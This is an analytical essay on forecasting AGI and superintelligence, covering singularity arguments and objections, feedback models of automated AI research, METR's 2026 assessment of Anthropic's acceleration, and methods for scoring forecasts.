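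If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, since 1.1^49 is about 107. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both sequences begin with the same step, so if we saw one AI design a better one, we still wouldn't know which sequence had started.

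Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the others people care about. This is close to the argument for forecasting automated AI research, and it has the same weakness, since programming might improve explosively while other abilities barely change. Chalmers replies that a system needn't have the other abilities itself if it can build systems that do.

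The argument is little help with dates, because Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A forecaster who expects superintelligence a year after AGI needs a separate argument for that interval. Earlier forecasts that named a year did not come true. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

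### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that its intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of humans. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks its defenders have offered far too little evidence for it.

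Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that Alan Turing differed fairly little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis as little more than a plausible guess.

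Thorstad's first positive argument is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind that growth fell 18-fold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish go first. An AI might fish faster than a person, but the remaining fish are just as hard to catch.

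Bottlenecks would also limit the speedup. As with coding uplift, if AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole can go at most ten times as fast as before. There are also physical limits, since chip factories take years to build and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.

Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Leading chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent.

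The last of these objections depends heavily on the scale of measurement. In chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds. Steady gains were enough to take chess programs past every human player. Chalmers admits that the argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. That makes "explosion" a poor thing to forecast, but it doesn't show that AI will stay near human level.

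In the transistor example, research became 18 times less productive, but the doublings continued because companies spent vastly more on it. AI that does research would likewise add to the supply of researchers. Genewein and colleagues describe the outcome as a race between two exponential processes, one making research faster and the other making it harder. Early on, nobody can reliably measure which process is ahead.

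Thorstad's objections are much stronger against some stages than others. He accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". TED-AI might well be that close, since it only has to match top experts. Even if research could speed up by no more than ten times, ten years of progress would take one year. But his objections are serious for a forecast of AI++, which depends on growth continuing across many generations.

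He is also mainly concerned with machines that improve themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, a new kind of AI, and large groups of AIs working together. Groups would avoid some of his objections, because a company could copy an AGI without discovering anything new. It isn't clear how much a million copies of one model would achieve, though, since human groups benefit from members who know different things.

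Genewein and colleagues add an obstacle that Thorstad doesn't discuss, which they call the evaluation problem. Developers improve an AI by scoring its work, but they have no scalable way to score general abilities that exceed their own. AIs could help write the tests, but in 2026 METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AIs designed for them were useful. This obstacle therefore deserves as much attention as the supply of chips.

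### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AGI is the kind of event that can have a date. Their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb. The explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb changed the world almost immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI. When OpenAI released o3 that year, the economist Tyler Cowen thought AGI had arrived, while others saw a marginal improvement. Businesses and governments had no reason to act differently depending on who was right.

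This objection is strong against dating "AGI" without defining it, but weaker against dating a threshold that has a test and a judge. Such a threshold can have a date even if nothing dramatic happens that day, just as a law can set the voting age at 18 even though people become adults gradually.

In their better-known argument, which is about adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Electricity, computers and the internet took that long because people had to develop products, retrain workers, reorganise companies and change laws. Disappointment with GPT-5 won Narayanan and Kapoor new supporters, which puzzled them because their view never depended on progress in AI stalling.

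A forecaster can accept all of this without changing the predicted date of any stage defined by ability. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and slow adoption delays only the last two. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is fair, though Narayanan and Kapoor's view also predicts a gradual start, so a gradual start can't count against it.

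Adoption affects the later stages only at AI companies, which have to use AI before it can speed up their research. Hospitals, for example, could take 20 years to adopt AI without delaying a SAR. AI companies face fewer barriers to adoption than almost anyone else, because they build the tools, employ people who like using them and don't need a regulator's approval to automate their own programming.

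Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument against the step from AGI to superintelligence. They think many limits on AI are external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Some abilities may require data that people have to supply, or experience of the real world. Researchers may also concentrate on popular ideas and overlook the ones that matter. These are versions of Thorstad's bottlenecks, and it is unknown whether they slow progress or stop it. The 2025 essay acknowledges that self-improvement could be possible and recommends early-warning systems for it. It also notes that AGI could exist long before AI that improves itself, or long after.

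### Jagged abilities

AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, a pattern called jaggedness. If AGI requires at least human level at everything, it arrives only when the weakest ability reaches that level, and by then most of the others will be far above it. A merely human-level AI may therefore never exist. Genewein and colleagues accept that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's AI methods, cited jaggedness as a reason to doubt that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026).

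METR found in 2025 that AI's time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than its horizons for programming. If that gap persists, an AI that can handle ordinary computer-use tasks a month long will be able to handle programming tasks three to eight years long. It would have met some forecasters' thresholds for an Automated Coder well before then.

If superintelligence (ASI) means being far above people at virtually everything, the first AGI won't necessarily be close to it, although people sometimes conclude that it will be. AI's weakest abilities determine when it reaches both AGI and ASI. An AI that has just become passable at its worst subject still has to become superb at it, however good its mathematics is. Its other strengths may help it get there faster, but that is a claim about how AI improves and needs its own evidence.

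The best reply to jaggedness is to define stages by which workers a company could replace with AI. An Automated Coder doesn't need a human-like mix of abilities, since it might make up for poor judgement about design by writing and testing a hundred versions. The test is whether the company would miss its engineers more than the AI, which can be answered however uneven the AI's abilities are. The same test applies to a SAR, with research staff in place of engineers.

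This reply works less well for the later stages. TED-AI and ASI have to excel at *virtually all* cognitive tasks, so a single persistent weakness could delay them for years after AI has changed the world in other ways. Defining TED-AI by the share of remote jobs it could automate helps, since an AI can do many jobs without being good at everything. ASI has no similar definition, because no existing workforce does what an ASI is supposed to do.

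### Testing the order against 2026

In 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

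In the same year, METR found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Most people would probably have expected an AI that could prove such theorems to be able to do a few hours of office work.

This is awkward for scales that rank abilities by how impressive they are in people. On OpenAI's levels, AI has reached "innovators" in mathematics while its "agents" are still unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described "powerful AI" with a list of abilities that included proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. AI has now proved unsolved theorems, but that doesn't guarantee it has the other abilities on the list.

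Other ladders hold up because their order is partly a matter of definition. Anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person is also more intelligent than the average one, so Chalmers's AI+ can't come before AI. A SAR has to code as well as an AC, so SAR can't come before AC. An order that follows from definitions can't be wrong, but it doesn't help us predict how long AI will spend at each stage, and AI could reach two stages on the same day. The order of SIAR and TED-AI is a prediction that could be wrong, because an AI could become far better than people at AI research while still trailing experts in law, or match experts in every field before pulling far ahead in research.

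The results of 2026 fit better with an order based on how easy the work is to check. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, which helps both with training a model and with sorting good attempts from bad ones. Nobody can check a research strategy or a legal negotiation that way. If this pattern holds, AI will reach expert level last where success is hardest to define. This is only one year's evidence, though, and companies also chose to put a lot of effort into mathematics.

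### Multiplying the probabilities

Even if each stage is likely to follow from the last, a whole sequence may not be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by some date, a 60% chance that AI research then becomes fully automated within two years, and a 60% chance that superintelligence follows within two more. The chance of the whole sequence on that schedule is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18

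The chance that all three steps happen is therefore less than one in five, even though each step is given at least an even chance. The result is also sensitive to small changes in these figures. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 29%, and lowering them by ten gives 10%.

The multiplication is valid only if each later figure is conditional on the stages before it. The 60% for automated research has to mean 60% if AGI has arrived on time, not 60% overall. Multiplying overall chances can make the answer far too low. Suppose the forecaster instead gives overall chances by 2035 of 50% for AGI, 30% for automated research and 18% for superintelligence. If each stage requires the one before, the chance of all three is 18%, the same as the chance of superintelligence. Multiplying the three figures would give 2.7%.

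The product also covers only one route to superintelligence, on one schedule. Superintelligence could arrive without fully automated research, or a year later than that schedule, so its total probability is higher than that of any single scenario.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that ASI would follow an Automated Coder within three years. He later put his median for the Automated Coder's arrival at January 2030. If the speed of the later stages doesn't depend on when the coder arrives, these two figures imply at least a 30% chance of ASI by January 2033. In the AI Futures Project's model, an earlier coder tends to be followed by faster progress, which would raise the figure. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right, and suspects that a late arrival could be followed by very fast progress because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

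## Estimating how fast later stages would follow

Forecasters can't estimate how long AI will take to get from one stage to the next by extending trends from when people did the research, because AI that does research changes how soon the next AI arrives. They instead use a model of this feedback, in which better software speeds up research and faster research improves the software. Its equations come from economic research on how new ideas drive growth.

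### The feedback model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company's AI can do with a given amount of computing power. In the model, it improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β) · E^λ, which falls as the software improves unless effort keeps rising.

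Research effort combines labour, L, with experiment compute, K, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas:

E = L^a · K^(1−a)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 1, only labour matters. If a is 0.5, doubling the labour without adding compute raises effort by 41%.

While people supply the labour, L grows only as fast as the company hires. Now suppose AI supplies all of it. When the software gets twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research labour, so L is proportional to S. If K is fixed, the growth rate of S then varies as

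S^(aλ − β)

If aλ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without any new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If aλ is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers' ability to find them, and growth slows.

For example, suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so λ/β = 1.5, and the first doubling of S takes four months.

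| Weight of labour (a) | aλ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% less time | 23 months |
| 0.67 | 0 | the same time | 40 months |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 7% more time | 56 months |

With a = 1, S becomes infinite after 31 months. No real system could do that, but the model implies that several stages would pass in quick succession. With a = 0.5, the same λ and β produce a slowdown.

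Progress can still be fast during such a slowdown. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100. With a = 0.5, the growth rate immediately quadruples. It then falls by about 7% with each doubling of S, so it returns to its old level only after S has doubled 20 times, a millionfold improvement. So ruling out an explosion doesn't show that superintelligence would take decades to follow AGI.

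### Returns to research

The ratio λ/β measures the return to research, which is roughly how many times the software doubles each time the total research to date doubles. Tadepalli (2026) estimated returns from recent data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using a measure similar to one that Eth and Davidson proposed in 2025.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle. An explosion needs both, because with efficiency gains alone the company has to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do, and with capability gains alone the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

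The estimated return was 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and one occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would reduce uncertainty about an explosion more than measuring any other input better.

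The 49% may be too high, because Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. In the simpler model above, a return of 1.07 leads to acceleration only if a is greater than 0.93, which would mean researchers hardly need compute for experiments.

According to Lifland and colleagues, Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year if an explosion happens. Anyone who quotes that estimate should also give the probability of an explosion.

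### Whether labour can replace compute

A company short of experiment compute might make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high if one input can easily replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies:

- If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires only that λ is larger than β.
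- If σ is exactly 1, the formula for E above applies, and aλ has to be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour only doubles it. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could have set one off.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

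But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to their size needed more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

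The two estimates come from the same data but support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Forecasters can't yet determine from the econometric evidence whether limited compute would prevent an explosion. The answer depends heavily on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

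### Research judgement

A researcher with better judgement learns more from each experiment. In the model, making every experiment twice as informative has the same effect as doubling K. If AI's judgement improves along with the rest of its software, effective experiment compute can grow even while the number of chips stays fixed. In the example with a = 0.5, progress accelerates after all if each doubling of S makes experiments more than 26% more informative.

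Nobody has measured how AI's research taste compares with human researchers', but in the simulations that Lifland and colleagues consider most consistent with recent progress, it typically equalled the median researcher's in September 2026.

Judgement also complicates the labour term, because L treats many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If Tadepalli is right, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher will help much less than the simple model predicts.

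### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this feedback has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

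METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which removes more than half of the acceleration. METR suggested that the main analysis may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 would be too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

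METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at the company reported "signs of life".

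The redactions cover most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and they include estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar but more cautious. In its public August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)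 calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's motives don't clearly favour a high or a low number. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public, a time when fast progress is good publicity. But its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down.

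### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute didn't speed up, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She used 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
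2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months at that pace, it may need to be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a labour uplift of about 12x. A tenfold labour uplift is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way.

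The first two steps are easy to repeat with other inputs. The table assumes that algorithms normally account for 60% of AI progress, and it leaves out the third step.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of algorithms | Labour uplift if a = 0.6 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.3x | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.2x | 3.6x | 4.7x | 6.9x |
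| 2x | 2.7x | 5.1x | 7.1x | 11.6x |

Cotra's tenfold figure is near the top of the range that METR's results support. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it sped up overall progress about 1.7 times, and the required uplift for researchers falls from 7.1x to 4.7x. If overall progress sped up only 1.4 times, the required uplift is less than 3x even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

Estimates that start from researchers' work instead of benchmark scores are mostly lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tried to convert this into researcher uplift. If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI speeds up nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or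 2.8x. Kwa concluded that it was above 2x if a line of code was still worth as much, but others at METR disagreed.

Ryan Greenblatt was more sceptical in the spring. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up at 1.6x for engineering and only 1.15x to 1.2x for overall progress. METR's assessment in November was a surprise partly because of estimates like these.

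### The forecasts of 10 November

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All now expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so some thought both stages were more likely than not to arrive within about a year.

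This was a big change. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put his median for SAR at the end of 2028. His version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

When a model assigns something a 4% probability and a measurement then suggests that it happened, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose METR would get a result like this half the time if the acceleration were real, and one time in ten if it weren't. Someone who fully believed the 4% should then raise it to only about 17%. The forecasters raised theirs much more, which makes sense only if they had also lost confidence in the model. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

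They still used the model for one of their new forecasts. They left its inputs unchanged and selected the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This forecast seems the least reliable of their estimates, because it depends on rare combinations of inputs in a model that had just failed.

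Their simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 for research taste to mid-2028 for self-reported labour uplift. One extended Anthropic's published chart of how much of its research work AI does at various levels of automation, and gave late 2027. Another used the extra uplift that comes with each additional point on the ECI, and gave July or December 2027.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic. If something unusual happened there in late 2025, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

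### Objections to the acceleration

One possible explanation for the steeper trend is the release of a larger model. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's earlier models, and a single jump in size could look like faster growth on a chart that covers only a year. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart don't, because they continue along the steeper line.

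dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test a mixture of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research makes it 1.69 times. So the jump may explain part of the 1.9, but a good deal of acceleration remains. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently.

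*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of comments that began in 2024, raises a more troubling objection. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic just got the same boost a year later.

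This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. However, METR credits AI with the current acceleration, not with starting it. Epoch AI also attributed the industry's earlier acceleration to reasoning models, so one cause could have followed the other. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI has become the main cause, so an outsider can reasonably give nostalgebraist's explanation a substantial probability.

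Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. If Anthropic has recently trained its models more heavily on the kinds of task that AECI includes, their scores would have risen faster than their general usefulness. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models for benchmarks less than other companies do, but Anthropic could still be doing more of it than it used to. The benchmarks are also nearly saturated, and METR warns that its figures cover only well-specified tasks.

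Self-reports are a problem mainly for the 12x figure, which seems to confirm Cotra's calculation. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In the early-2025 trial that METR (2026) revisited in February, developers who used AI took 19% longer.

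The benchmark estimate doesn't depend on self-reports, so inflated ones don't refute it, but the match between 10x and 12x could be a coincidence if the self-reports are inflated.

Randomised trials are a better way to measure uplift. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable users took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models, but the pilot didn't measure how fast people work without AI, and script speed is unusually easy to score.

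### Two ways compute could matter

Experiment compute could also have grown faster than before, even if training compute didn't. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise they would have to wait for results. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

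It also greatly reduces the labour uplift that the acceleration implies. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's with a = 0.55. If algorithms have to improve 2.7 times as fast and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise about sixfold. If experiment compute is 2.7 times its trend level, labour has to rise only 2.7-fold. This seems to be the weakest point in Cotra's calculation, and Anthropic could resolve it by publishing how much compute its researchers use.

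For the later stages, the source of the speed-up matters as much as its size. AI labour can grow along with the software, as the feedback model assumes. A company can also move compute from other uses to experiments, but once it has no more to move, it has to wait for new chips.

The cost of running AI could become a limit too. dprkay notes that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most heavily roughly doubled their spending on it between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, a company can afford only a few more doublings. More efficient models would help, which is again why Tadepalli considers efficiency so important.

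Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit, but the details are redacted. A compute shortage might also be hard to see in advance, because in the model with a = 0.5, research slows gradually as labour grows faster than compute.

### What 2027 could show

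The explanations make different predictions about the next year.

| Observation in 2027 | If AI is speeding up its own development | If the causes were temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores | Stays at the new rate or rises | Returns towards the old rate |
| OpenAI's and Google's progress | Speeds up again as they automate more research | Stays on the trend since 2024 |
| Progress while experiment compute grows at its old rate | Remains fast | Slows |
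| Randomised trials on open-ended research, with and without AI | Uplift of several times | Uplift of less than about 2x |

AECI scores should show fairly clearly by the autumn which of two rates progress is following. METR's trend line rises by about 29 points a year, compared with an earlier rate of about 15. By October 2027 the two rates would produce scores 14 points apart, equal to nearly six months of progress at the current pace. Saturated benchmarks could make the difference harder to see, so the test works best if Anthropic adds harder ones and METR can check them.

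A steady rate of 29 points would count against a one-off jump, but it would also make the forecasts of SAR and TED-AI in 2027 harder to defend than a rising rate would. In the feedback model, a constant growth rate means that aλ and β are about equal, so AI's help is growing just fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra's third step implies that labour uplift would then have to keep growing all year. If trials showed a flat uplift alongside steady progress, something other than AI labour would have to be sustaining the pace.

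The second row would test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reasoning models, so if its progress doubles again in 2027, a delayed speed-up from those models can't be the cause. If Anthropic keeps its faster pace while OpenAI's pace remains the same as it has been since 2024, the company-specific explanation becomes more likely.

Companies would have to publish new data for the third row. A monthly figure for experiment compute, on a consistent scale, would be enough to show whether progress depends on it. The most informative case would be a company that runs short of chips while its AI keeps improving. If its research doesn't slow, AI labour can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity is closer to the truth.

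The trials need to include work that requires judgement, such as choosing which of several ideas to test with a limited compute budget. If compute turns out to limit research, a twofold improvement in choosing experiments would matter much more for the later stages than a tenfold uplift at writing code. METR could also look for the first highly significant contribution to model training that an AI makes without human help. It found none at Anthropic in 2026, and a SAR would have to make such contributions routinely.

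## Scoring forecasts and revising them

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, and even then there is only one event to score. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, so nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can partly address this by also making predictions that will resolve within a year or two, giving a range for each, and identifying which step of their argument each result tests.

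### Predictions that can be scored

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody can grade this prediction because the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich is otherwise unusually careful about grading. He counts two of last year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he judges it on all of them.

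Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 was also vague. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research restated it as a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which would have shown early on whether AI was on course to meet the forecast.

A forecast can also be hard to score because it is conditional. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible, but if AGI comes later than they forecast, they could blame a deliberate slowdown. A forecast like this should therefore state in advance what would count as a deliberate slowdown.

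### A simple score

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, provide a real example. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd says he gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, so the table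 counts the event as having happened.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| More confident experts, by 2040 | 81% | 0.04 |
| Less confident experts, by 2040 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Todd, by the end of 2027 | 7% | 0.86 |

Todd's deadline was much earlier, so a lower probability was reasonable, and his score isn't directly comparable with the other two.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%, but 0.30 by rounding up to 100%.

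Telling skill from luck takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten unrelated events will see six or fewer happen 12% of the time, so that result is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting bots and found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

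Forecasting questions about AI are also less independent than they look. A new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks at the same time, so ten wrong forecasts in one year may all come from the same mistake.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is the most thorough grading of an AGI scenario, and both of its writers also worked on the scenario. It compares *AI 2027* with actual events and expresses the results as a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, a pace of about a third.

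In February 2026, they estimated that progress across all the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary look at newer data. The table shows some of the individual results, with the September 2026 figures from Todd.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
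| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
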